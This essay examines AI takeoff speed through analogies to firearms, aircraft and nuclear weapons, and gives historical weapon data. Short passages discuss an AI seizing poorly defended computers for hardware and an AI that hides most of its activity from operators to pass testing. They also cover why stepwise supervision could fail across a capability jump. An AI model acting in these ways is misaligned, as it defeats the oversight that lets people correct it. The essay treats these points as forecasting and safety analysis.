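# Guns, Aircraft and Nuclear Weapons as Analogies for AI Takeoff

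## The takeoff debate and why it turns to old technologies

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how long it will last and how abruptly it will begin. Because nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff, they reason partly from how AI systems work and partly from how earlier technologies developed, often firearms, aircraft and nuclear weapons.

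*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the speed of takeoff affects what people can do beforehand. If ability climbs gradually, researchers can test systems slightly below human level, and governments will notice that something large is under way. Many companies and states will shape the outcome, so nobody will control it. If ability jumps, researchers will need to have safety methods ready in advance, without trial and error on similar systems. Whoever builds the first such system may also gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others.

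### Speed and continuity

LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on a forum where much of the debate took place, pairs "slow" with "soft" and "fast" with "hard", and describes a soft takeoff as taking years or decades. These terms conflate the speed of a takeoff with its continuity. A takeoff is fast if it is short. Progress is continuous if it follows the existing trend, however steep, and discontinuous if ability jumps well above what the trend predicted.

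The research group AI Impacts measures such jumps by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, they deliver at once. For example, its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* identifies a 2007 jump worth a bit over five years in a record of chess programs' ratings. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The group excludes quantities that start from zero. The number of scooters of a given model, for instance, goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress on this measure but is uninteresting. Aircraft and atomic bombs were both the first of their kind, so the result for them depends heavily on which quantity one measures.

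A takeoff can be fast or slow, and either kind can be continuous or discontinuous. Tom Davidson, who models the economics of AI, expects a fast, continuous one. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, reports that he forecasts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The essay compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which rises without sudden jumps but is still dangerously steep.

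Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a fast, discontinuous takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts a new kind of AI, unlike the large language models behind today's chatbots. He thinks it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to get this AI from "seemingly irrelevant" to far beyond human ability.

The sceptic's position in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the disagreements about AI risk, is an example of a slow and continuous takeoff. The sceptic expects no jump, no runaway feedback, and an economy that still needs years or longer to double. A takeoff could also be slow and discontinuous, though the combination seems odd. If engineers tried to copy a human brain in software, getting 99% of the way there would presumably produce far less than 99% of the brain's abilities, according to the same project, so a working copy would bring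 a sudden jump in abilities. If improving the copy then proved very hard, the rest of the takeoff could still last decades.

Ben Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) made a related distinction between the "sudden emergence" of AGI and an "explosive aftermath". He argued that people had tended to assume the two come together because nobody had explicitly separated them.

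### The picture of sudden takeoff

The idea that AI progress could become explosive goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whom Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* quotes. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Later writers call the loop recursive self-improvement.

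In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson debated AI takeoff at length on the blog Overcoming Bias. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records the exchange, which takes its name from "foom", a sound effect for a very rapid takeoff. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades and no single moment of takeoff. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

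Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) uses a bond to explain the feedback in AI self-improvement. If an investor spends the interest, total returns grow linearly, y = mt. If the investor uses it to buy more bonds, growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, so returns grow exponentially, y = e^(mt). People have so far improved technology with brains that stayed roughly the same, but an AI that rewrites its own algorithms is like the investor who buys more bonds. Yudkowsky thought such a process would either peter out or run away, and that only an improbably well-tuned law of diminishing returns would hold it to a pace humans could follow.

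The equation doesn't fully support his conclusion. With m at 0.03 per year, y doubles about every 23 years; with m at 0.7 per hour, it doubles about every hour. The algebra gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Both curves are also smooth, so while feedback can make a takeoff fast, a jump needs some further cause.

Yudkowsky also offered other causes of a fast takeoff. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brain anatomy, which he said "lightly suggests" that general intelligence is like a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is in. An AI might also suddenly gain much more hardware, by renting it or by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. In *What I Think, If Not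 Why*, from the same month, he added that a well-designed mind would need so little data that a small group of programmers could teach it. These arguments are the basis for the image of one obscure project overtaking the world.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for a reading group, reports the central formula:

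rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, at first because success would attract money and people, and later because the system would pass the crossover, his term for the point at which its own work drives most of its further improvement. Recalcitrance might fall, because a project could buy more hardware, have its AI read the whole internet, or find one last missing insight when everything else was ready. He distinguished slow takeoffs (decades or centuries) from moderate ones (months or years) and fast ones (minutes to days). He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not exclude a slow one.

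One participant in the reading group asked why easy gains would remain once a project reached human level, since a project that could benefit from more hardware or from reading the internet would surely have used both on the way there. The most influential case for continuity rests on much the same idea.

### "A crappier version first"

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). His first premise is that a somewhat worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version earlier. His second is that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would have almost as large an effect on growth and military power. Together, these premises imply that AI will already have transformed the world by the time the incredibly intelligent system arrives, and that this system will improve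 only modestly on its immediate predecessors.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to the feedback loop. He argued that developers will have AI that is only moderately good at improving itself some time before they have AI that excels at it, so the loop will speed up gradually. He thought the general pattern had a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He said he would be pretty persuaded of a sudden takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as the arguments that nuclear weapons would be a jump.

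Christiano called his own view "slow takeoff", which is confusing because he was predicting something very fast in calendar terms. His test for it is that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. The test measures whether the intermediate stage lasts long enough for people to live through it. It doesn't measure jumps directly, so a perfectly smooth takeoff squeezed into eighteen months would fail it.

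In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky largely granted the first premise, that one can always find a precursor in hindsight. He disputed the second, arguing that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. He asked where one could find a cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also doubted that intermediate AI would show up in economic statistics at all, because regulators can keep a self-driving car off the road for years after it works.

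Yudkowsky's favourite example was chimpanzees, which Christiano agreed were the best argument for a fast takeoff. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology. An optimizer can stumble into enormous gains on a measure it has been ignoring, he argued, but AI companies will not ignore usefulness. Yudkowsky replied that a fairly small number of genetic changes had still made possible everything from farming to nuclear engineering, so similar steps must exist for AI developers to find. That seems right, but it leaves open whether developers would find such a step before they had collected most of the smaller gains on the way to it. Primate evolution can't settle this, because nobody was trying to collect those gains.

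Christiano similarly attributed several of Yudkowsky's other examples to fields with too little interest and money to develop the intermediate steps. His claim is therefore that cruder versions come first if enough people are trying to build them and if they do anything useful. The history of technology offers at least some evidence of how often both conditions hold.

### Choosing the comparison

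Taking the outside view means forecasting from how similar past cases went rather than from the inner workings of the case at hand. Those past cases are the reference class. A builder who expects a kitchen to take four months because the last ten did is taking the outside view, with those ten kitchens as the reference class.

Participants in the takeoff debate disagree about which precedents to compare AI to. Christiano prefers the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, chess engines, computers, ships and world output. Yudkowsky prefers Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and the step from chimpanzees to humans. Readers of Astral Codex Ten will know this exchange as "reference class tennis". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* takes it to an absurd extreme, where AI must be slow because it comes in a hard case, like a turtle, or fast because it is dangerous, like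 a tiger. Yudkowsky had concluded by 2013 that the available analogies contradict one another and that one has to reason directly about the underlying mechanisms, though he continued to use the chimpanzee comparison.

A more modest use of the outside view is to decide who has the burden of proof. AI Impacts first asks how often technologies jump, and then whether AI has some feature that makes it an exception. Even Byrnes, who expects a jump, concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely see sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. *AGI is not a milestone*, which rejects the idea of a critical point after which humanity can no longer stay in control, calls nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI.

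Guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons are more useful analogies than turtles and tigers because each comes with an explanation of why progress was gradual or sudden. Guns illustrate the ordinary case, in which makers add one invention after another and the weapon improves gradually over centuries. Aircraft illustrate a jump that a few people could make because hardly anyone else was trying. Nuclear weapons illustrate a jump that extra effort would not have made gradual, because a nuclear explosion is impossible until the builders have every necessary piece in place.

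## Two reasons a technology can jump: little effort, or nothing works until everything does

In 2020 Sammy Martin, a researcher interested in philosophy and AI alignment, wrote an essay asking whether AI will undergo discontinuous progress. He started with technology in general. If engineers can do something well after a year's work, they can usually do it slightly less well after 0.9 years, because nearly every technology combines many smaller innovations and usually still works without a few of them.

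Each small innovation may arrive abruptly. A new engine part might do nothing for most of its development and then start working within a few months, so its usefulness would follow a steep S-shaped curve. But different parts start working in different years, so the sum of many such curves rises fairly steadily.

Martin treated continuous progress as the default but allowed two kinds of exception. In the low-effort case, so few people are working on a technology that one team can make several of the component breakthroughs in a row. In the fundamental case, the technology does nothing useful until all its parts are in place or it crosses some physical threshold, so even an enormous workforce has little to show until then. He thought there were enough of these exceptions that someone who predicts a jump doesn't face an overwhelming burden of proof.

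### A technology with ten components

Suppose a technology has ten components, and a busy field completes one each year. If the technology's value is proportional to the share completed, the value rises by 10% of its final level every year, so no step is worth more than one year of earlier progress.

Now suppose hardly anyone is interested. Hobbyists complete one component every five years. After twenty years they have four, and then a dedicated team completes the other six in one year, raising the value from 40% to 100%. At the old rate those six components would have taken thirty years, so AI Impacts would measure this as a thirty-year discontinuity. The components are the same as in the busy field, but if ten teams had been competing all along, one would have sold a version with five components and another would have followed with six.

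In the fundamental case, the value stays at zero through nine years of work, then rises to 100% when the tenth component is ready. The size of this jump in years is undefined, because the earlier rate of progress was zero. We can only get a sensible number by comparing the new technology with whatever people used before. If the older technology delivers 5% of the new one's value and gains half a percentage point a year, it would need 190 years to catch up. The measured size of a fundamental jump therefore depends a lot on how slowly the older technology was improving.

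Most real technologies presumably lie somewhere in between. A simple way to represent this is

value = (share of components completed)^k

With k = 1, value is proportional to the share completed. The higher k is, the more a missing component costs.

| Share completed | Value if k = 1 | Value if k = 5 | Value if k = 45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 40% | 1% | about 0% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | about 0% |
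| 90% | 90% | 59% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At k = 5, the last fifth of the components provides two thirds of the value. The technology looks disappointing for most of its history, but it doesn't really jump. The ninth component adds 26 percentage points and the tenth adds 41, so the last year adds about 1.6 times as much as the year before. At k = 45, the last component adds more than a hundred times as much as the one before it.

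Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree, roughly, about the size of k. Yudkowsky describes a precursor with 95% of the technology and less than 10% of the impact, which corresponds to a k of about 45. Christiano's premise that a slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect requires a k not far above 1.

### What each cause predicts

More effort splits a low-effort jump into smaller steps, because rival teams release partial versions as they go, but it doesn't split a fundamental jump. Ten times as many engineers might finish the last component much earlier, but all of the technology's value would still arrive on the day they finished it.

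The two causes also differ in whether partial versions of the technology could have been sold. In the low-effort case, partial versions would have been useful but nobody bothered to make them, whereas in the fundamental case they are useless. Investors who want some income before the technology is finished will therefore stay away, which leaves the work to governments and enthusiasts. So a fundamental barrier can itself be the reason for low effort, which makes the two causes hard to tell apart in a single history. Martin ran into this problem with aircraft. He attributed their jump mostly to low effort but conceded that there are few useful stages between a glider and an aeroplane.

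Scientists can sometimes foresee a fundamental jump. If physics sets the threshold, they can calculate roughly where it lies before anyone crosses it. But they need the relevant theory first. Nobody in 1800 could have calculated a critical mass, and there is no comparable theory of intelligence today. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes points out that ignorance of nuclear physics once held back nuclear chain reactions, and asks whether ignorance of something else is now holding back a new kind of AI. Low-effort jumps have no threshold that scientists can calculate. The best warning is probably a large prize that very few people are pursuing.

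A low-effort jump is likely to come from a small team with unusual motives, since people with ordinary motives have stayed out of the field, while a fundamental jump favours whoever can assemble the complete set of parts. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who joined a later session with Yudkowsky and Christiano, noted that physics made an atomic bomb require rare materials, many scientists and a large industrial project. He thought one person would have built it quietly if physics had allowed that, much as Andrew Wiles spent seven years secretly proving Fermat's Last Theorem. So although a large state project built the first atomic bomb, this doesn't imply that a large project will build the first AGI, even if AGI turns out to be a fundamental case.

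### From the two causes to AI

Martin then applied the distinction to AI. People who expect AGI generally expect it to be hugely valuable. If they are right, many people will work on it, and they will probably find any slightly worse version they can build and sell sooner. That rules out the low-effort case, so a jump in AI would need a fundamental reason. He reviewed the existing arguments for such a reason and found none decisive.

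The first step of the argument, that valuable technologies attract effort, is reasonable but doesn't always hold, because investors fund what they expect to profit from and an inventor may capture very little of an invention's value. It has held up well for AI as a whole. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Byrnes in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, counted the massive investment in AI as evidence for a gradual takeoff. He thought it should shift the odds by about two to one, which would matter little to someone who began very confident of a jump.

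The second step assumes that high effort makes progress smooth, but this holds only if effort has been high for long enough to use up the easy gains. Christiano attributed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, to a change from individual programmers to a large laboratory. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds. In both situations, a sudden increase in effort makes progress jump, even though the field is well funded and the reward is obvious.

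Low effort and missing parts may also not be the only causes. In the ten-component example, suppose nine components are worth 4% each and the tenth is worth 64%. The technology works from the beginning, so it isn't an all-or-nothing case, and adding staff would not divide the tenth component into smaller ones. Martin mentioned the possibility of a single AI breakthrough that produces nearly all of the gain, and seems to have counted it among the fundamental reasons. That is sensible, but it makes the category broader than "nothing works until everything does".

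In the session with Yudkowsky and Christiano, Bensinger and Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, argued about whether AI has a fundamental reason to jump. Bensinger imagined an alien who tells people in 1800 that totally new physics will one day let them build bombs able to destroy cities. He thought those people would learn almost nothing about such bombs from the history of ships and buildings, and that they would do better with even very uncertain reasoning about the physics.

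Shah mostly agreed about nuclear weapons. If one technology in twenty had made a jump of the relevant kind, he would start with a 5% probability of a jump and raise it on hearing "totally new physics". He would also start at about 5% for AI, but he had heard nothing comparable to raise it, because he saw no reason to think the human brain was different in kind from an artificial neural network.

Bensinger replied that the arrival of humans is the relevant precedent, and that people who know they are inventing something like a new human should ignore the base rate for technology in general. He compared relying on that base rate to standing in a bookshop and worrying that it may not have the right book because most shops don't sell books. This is a good objection if AGI will differ from earlier AI in the way that humans differ from other animals. Shah argued that nobody had shown this, and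 until somebody does, the base rate seems like a fair starting point.

Martin suggested making the question more concrete by listing the abilities that AGI still needs and asking how much each is worth without the others. His list, taken from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, includes understanding language, learning cumulatively, discovering new kinds of action and managing one's own mental activity. Martin thought Christiano would expect an AI that was good at all of these except the last to be reasonably capable, while Yudkowsky's side would expect it to be much weaker than a system with the full set. His own intuition leaned towards Christiano's view, but he said he didn't know how seriously to take it.

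Yudkowsky gave a similar list in his exchange with Christiano. He supposed that chimpanzees already have perception, a library of concepts, memory for events and memory for skills, and that adding reflection produces humans. If AI developers assembled the same set, they could run it on a hundred times as much hardware, which evolution could not do. He offered this as an illustration rather than a forecast. In this example, the fundamental reason for a jump in AI would be an ability that adds little by itself but multiplies the value of everything else.

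### Whether valuable secrets stay neglected

Yudkowsky also rejected the claim that the low-effort case can't apply to AI. A lot of money can go into AI without much of it going into the approach that turns out to matter. In his discussion with Christiano, he used the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something people could know but that isn't yet widely known. He thought Christiano's view left no room for secrets about AGI, so that nobody could spend $1 billion on the key path before anybody else had spent $100 million on it.

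He thought this was a poor description of how technology develops. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, other companies were spending billions on better software, but no other team of about 15 people with that much computing power was building a similar system. He also argued that if investors and governments reliably acted on valuable knowledge, factories for mRNA vaccines would have been ready before the Covid-19 pandemic. In his view, advances very often come from places where investment "wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap".

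Christiano answered in a later session that he held two separate beliefs. The first is that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, which he considered a strong empirical fact about technology. The second is that larger returns attract more people, which he considered a slightly weaker fact about society. A secret, in the sense used in Yudkowsky and Christiano's debate, leads to a sudden jump only if neither belief holds, so that an idea has a huge effect after little work and almost nobody is pursuing it.

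The two failures probably aren't independent, so if each happened one time in ten, they would probably coincide more than one time in a hundred. Christiano said that the more people have looked around in an area, the more confident one can be that large improvements there take a lot of work. So one should be less confident about areas where few people have looked, which are the areas where his second belief has already failed.

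Yudkowsky accepted that valuable things often take a lot of work, sometimes by 20 or even 200 people. He added that core research teams often don't scale well beyond about 50 people, and that there isn't always an earlier system that could do much of the same job. He thought that to rule out a jump, Christiano needed to show something more specific, such as that AGI will cost $100 billion, that several parties will spend $10 billion first, and that $10 billion will already buy many of the benefits.

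In a later session with Yudkowsky and Christiano, the researcher Carl Shulman gave a statistical version of Christiano's case. He argued that past ideas, including those in computer science, have been spread out enough for the law of large numbers to hold when thousands or millions of people contribute. Suppose each contributor adds an independent amount of progress each year, with a standard deviation equal to its average. The standard deviation of total yearly progress is then 50% of the average with four contributors and 1% with 10,000.

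The calculation fails if a single contribution can outweigh all the rest, but Shulman claimed that this has been rare. He expected feedback from AI to accelerate progress enormously, but said that a huge leap from one algorithm at that same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle".

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, clarified in the same session that Christiano expects smooth progress only in quantities that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost per mile of transport. The height flown could jump because almost nobody was trying to improve it. On this reading, AI has already had its equivalent of the first flight in AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that was far better than its rivals at recognising images. Since then, AI has been in the long period of investment and improvement that comes before a technology has large effects. Yudkowsky thinks AI's equivalent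 of the first flight is still to come.

If Cotra is right, AI's low-effort jump is over, and it was small because it happened while AI was still weak. Yudkowsky replied that AI, like travel, is a large category, and something new can start within it without being the culmination of earlier work. To settle this, one would need to know how much effort is going into approaches that are not yet popular and how good they could become. Investment figures for AI as a whole don't show either.

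### Byrnes's "brain in a box"

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes agrees that AI is a crowded field but says nearly everyone in it is working on large language models, which he thinks will never reach superintelligence. He expects a small group to develop a new kind of AI using algorithms modelled on how the brain learns, a scenario he calls "brain in a box in a basement".

His main evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He describes it as more or less one learning algorithm, built from 100 million repeating units. People can learn to pilot a new kind of robot in a few hours, without any change to the brain's design. Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex does this, and they still disagree about what its layers do. So there is at least one extremely valuable algorithm that nobody has managed to write down.

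That is a strong argument that there is a secret to find, but it gives much less reason to expect AI to improve suddenly once somebody began to find it. For that, Byrnes relies on two further claims. The first is that the new AI will need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics chip would be enough to train a system to human level, using less than a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model of 2023. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then attempt it, and a poor, obscure team would not be at a great disadvantage.

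Byrnes's second claim is that the new AI will do almost nothing impressive until it is nearly finished. Language models become useful early because they imitate what people have written. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, and he thinks any flaw serious enough to keep it from superintelligence would also keep it from doing useful intellectual work. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games only by playing against itself. He says it takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to take it far beyond that. He puts the time between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence at no more than about two years, and possibly close to zero.

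The ten-component example helps show why this scenario needs both causes of a jump. Suppose existing language models already provide 80% of the value that a rival ten-component technology will eventually have. The rival is of no commercial interest until its ninth component is ready, because until then customers can get something at least as good from language models. Part of a crowded field can therefore stay neglected because success elsewhere raises the standard that a newcomer has to meet.

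But the same success also limits the jump. When the new approach overtakes, the best available AI improves from 80% to 90% and then to 100%, which is ordinary progress. A large jump requires the new approach to get far ahead almost as soon as it overtakes the old one. Neglect can't explain that, so Byrnes points to improvements that would be easy to make to a working artificial brain, such as giving it more neurons, running it faster and making many copies that share what they learn.

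The natural reply is that developers would use these improvements earlier, to make up for what the unfinished system lacked. Byrnes answers that gradual progress requires some ingredient that is slow to improve, so one can't assume developers would already have dealt with every candidate. He can't think of an ingredient that would let the system do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work.

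Greenblatt replied to *Foom & Doom 1* that making the new method efficient would be the slow part. The first working version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain. He expects that more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody with a huge cluster of chips will have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research. Developers could also combine the new method with language models, which would bring its benefits forward. He added that although one could explain the core of modern language models in a 30-page guide, it still took many years of research to get from there to the models themselves.

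Other readers debated whether the brain's algorithm could be all-or-nothing. One argued that because evolution makes small changes and keeps those that help, the algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. If there are twenty, AI developers might find a few, build something like a very expensive AGI or one with the abilities of an unskilled worker, and then need years to find the rest. Another reader replied that engineers developed the steam engine step by step from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in. Whether a technology has useful intermediate stages can therefore depend on how it is developed, and reverse-engineering the brain might not produce any even though evolution must have.

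Byrnes also compared his undiscovered algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to show that an idea can be valuable and famous and still take a very long time to find. The hypothesis was still unproved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize, and he noted that the eventual proof might well be short and elegant. He also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like programming software and search engines. But if AI can help to settle problems like the Riemann hypothesis, it may also help to find new learning algorithms, and the companies with the most AI would then have a good chance of finding them first. Byrnes said he wasn't sure he cared whether language models would discover the new paradigm, because his concern is what happens afterwards, but it does matter for the "basement" part of the scenario.

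Greenblatt disagreed. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team, with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips, takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks before any better-resourced group has built powerful AI. He gave about a 10% chance to a sudden advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% to one at any point before extreme superintelligence. These are one person's judgements, but they show that someone can think the small-team scenario very unlikely and still take a substantial discontinuity seriously.

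### Supervising the next system

Martin thought the distinction mattered mainly for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Some alignment methods rely on weaker systems to supervise stronger ones. In Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification, for example, a person working with many copies of an AI trains a slightly better AI, then repeats the process with the better one. Martin argued that such methods could work even in a very fast takeoff, as long as ability rises in small increments. They would probably fail across a large jump, because the supervisors would be too weak to supervise the new system.

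If supervisors can reliably check a system up to 20% more capable than they are, they need 13 rounds to oversee a tenfold increase in ability, since 1.2^13 is about 10.7. In a takeoff lasting ten years, each round can take around nine months. In a takeoff lasting one year, each has to take four weeks, which would be very rushed but is conceivable. If ability rises tenfold in one step, the new system is immediately too capable for the supervisors to check reliably. Martin concluded that people who expect a large jump should prefer what he called ambitious approaches, which try to give an AI the right values in one attempt.

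The intermediate systems are also a source of labour. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes a critic's complaint that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, moves straight from current models to strong superintelligence. The critic thinks the period in between is the crucial one, because vast amounts of AI labour could then go into aligning the next generation of models.

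Byrnes expects no such period for the AI he has in mind. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that by the time the new systems are good enough to help with alignment research, they will find it much easier to invent superintelligence, which will need only a little more iteration. Developers could deliberately slow down only if one group was far ahead and had kept its algorithms secret. He thinks this would gain months at best. He therefore wants researchers to work out alignment methods and testing procedures while the new kind of AI still looks irrelevant.

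Continuous progress doesn't guarantee that stepwise supervision will work, either. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky considered an AI that wants to act against its operators and can hide 95% of what it is doing. It would expect them to catch it, so it would behave well, and supervisors who tested it thoroughly would see nothing wrong and approve it. A slightly more capable successor that can hide everything would have no reason to wait.

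## Firearms: eight centuries of gradual improvement

Martin uses guns as his example of ordinary progress. In his account, they began as worse weapons than crossbows and improved at a roughly continuous pace. The pace rose greatly during the Industrial Revolution, but he saw no jump.

Martin gave no figures for this. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, had already analysed more than 120 infantry weapons from Western Europe and the United States, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles. Their data allow at least a rough check of the claim.

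### From the hand cannon to the assault rifle

The oldest confirmed surviving gun is a bronze hand cannon from north-eastern China, made no later than 1288. Its European counterpart, the handgonne, was a metal tube with a small hole through which the soldier lit the powder by hand. The 1350 handgonne in Kott's data fires its ball at 149 metres per second, about three times the speed of an arrow from a longbow. In other respects it is much worse. It manages one shot every two minutes, against five a minute for the longbow, and its effective range is 25 metres, against 75. (Effective range here means the distance at which a soldier has an acceptable chance of hitting and disabling an enemy.)

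During the fifteenth century the harquebus gained a shoulder stock, a trigger and a matchlock, which lowered a burning cord into the priming powder. A soldier could now hold the gun steady with both hands and look at the target. The 1455 harquebus in the data reaches 50 metres but fires once a minute, half the rate of a thirteenth-century crossbow.

By the 1590s muskets fired balls at about 456 metres per second, and their ballistics hardly changed over the next century and a half. Krenn, Kalaus and Hall, in *Material Culture and Military History*, describe tests of 14 guns from an armoury in Graz, Austria, the earliest from 1571 and the latest from after 1750. The testers clamped each gun to a frame, fired it electrically with modern powder and tracked the bullet. They found no significant ballistic improvement between the sixteenth century and the eighteenth. Six of the ten long guns scattered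 their shots so widely that hitting a man-sized target at 100 metres was a matter of luck. A round ball leaves a smooth barrel with an uncontrollable spin, which makes it curve in flight, and it loses speed about three times as fast as a modern bullet.

This method leaves out the parts of the gun that did improve. According to Ostrowski's *The Replacement of the Composite Reflex Bow by Firearms* (2010), matchlocks misfired up to half the time and fired at most one shot a minute. Flintlocks, which strike a spark from a piece of flint, misfired about 15% of the time and fired two or three shots a minute. A matchlock could therefore deliver as little as half a successful shot a minute, while a flintlock delivered about two. The musket either stagnated for two centuries or became several times better, depending on what one measures.

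Gunsmiths improved accuracy with rifling, spiral grooves inside the barrel that spin the bullet and keep it on course. Rifling appeared early, and the oldest gun in the Graz tests is a rifle. But two of the three rifles in the tests scored poorly, and a bullet that fits the grooves tightly is hard to ram down a long barrel. Most infantry kept smooth barrels until the middle of the nineteenth century, when the Minié ball made rifles easier to load. It was small enough to slide down the barrel and expanded into the grooves when the gun fired.

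Another solution was to load the gun from the rear, or breech. AI Impacts' *Effects of breech loading rifles on historic trends in firearm progress* (2020) briefly examines whether this made the rate of fire jump. The best candidate for a jump was the Ferguson rifle, which British troops first used in 1777 and which fired about six rounds a minute. Well-trained British soldiers could already fire about four with ordinary muskets, so the gain was around 50%. The Ferguson was also too expensive and fragile for general use. No army made a breech-loader its standard weapon until 1841, when Prussia adopted the Dreyse needle gun, which also fired about six rounds a minute. Revolvers, which developed in parallel, were at least as fast.

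AI Impacts' initial impression was that breech-loading probably wasn't a discontinuity in firing rate. It did not try to measure overall military strength, so its comparison leaves out other advantages of breech-loaders, such as letting soldiers reload while lying down.

Automatic fire looks like a better candidate. In Kott's data, the Berdan rifle of 1870 fires seven rounds a minute and the M27 assault rifle of 2008 fires 700. The M27 figure is the mechanism's rate of fire, which no soldier could sustain for a full minute. Still, much of that hundredfold increase presumably came when guns began to reload themselves.

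### Eight centuries on one curve

No single property of these weapons rises steadily. The energy of the projectile as it leaves the weapon, for example, is about 110 joules for the longbow and 3,350 for the Brown Bess, the British musket of the eighteenth century, but only 1,660 for the M27. Kott and colleagues therefore combined four properties into one number, which they called a figure of regularity (FoR):

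FoR = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ × V^2.0 × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

V is the projectile's speed in metres per second, D is the effective range in metres, M is the projectile's mass in kilograms and R is the maximum number of shots per minute. Doubling the speed quadruples the FoR, doubling the range multiplies it by about five, and doubling the rate of fire raises it by only 31%.

For the Brown Bess, V² is about 208,800, D^2.35 is 25,500, M^0.61 is 0.123 and R^0.39 is 1.53. Multiplying these together and by 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ gives about 1,100. The last column below shows the results of the same calculation for the eight weapons that the paper lists as examples.

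| Weapon | Year | Speed (m/s) | Range (m) | Projectile (g) | Shots per minute | FoR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longbow | 1180 | 47 | 75 | 102 | 5 | 29 |
| Crossbow | 1250 | 45 | 75 | 84 | 2 | 16 |
| Handgonne | 1350 | 149 | 25 | 38 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Harquebus | 1455 | 240 | 50 | 28 | 1 | 70 |
| Wheel-lock musket | 1595 | 456 | 75 | 30 | 1 | 690 |
| Brown Bess musket | 1722 | 457 | 75 | 32 | 3 | 1,100 |
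| Berdan rifle | 1870 | 437 | 270 | 20 | 7 | 21,000 |
| M27 assault rifle | 2008 | 900 | 550 | 4 | 700 | 1,100,000 |

These numbers support Martin's claim that guns began as inferior weapons. The handgonne's score is a third of the crossbow's and a sixth of the longbow's. By 1455 the harquebus scores higher than both.

The date when guns overtook the longbow is less certain than it looks, because the formula is very sensitive to range. Ostrowski reports a trial in which a replica of a sixteenth-century English longbow shot arrows 230 to 330 metres. Hitting a man at a given distance is much harder than reaching it, so 75 metres may be a fair figure for effective range. But if the true figure were 110 metres, the longbow would equal the 1455 harquebus. At 200 metres it would score about 290, and only the muskets and their successors on the list would beat it.

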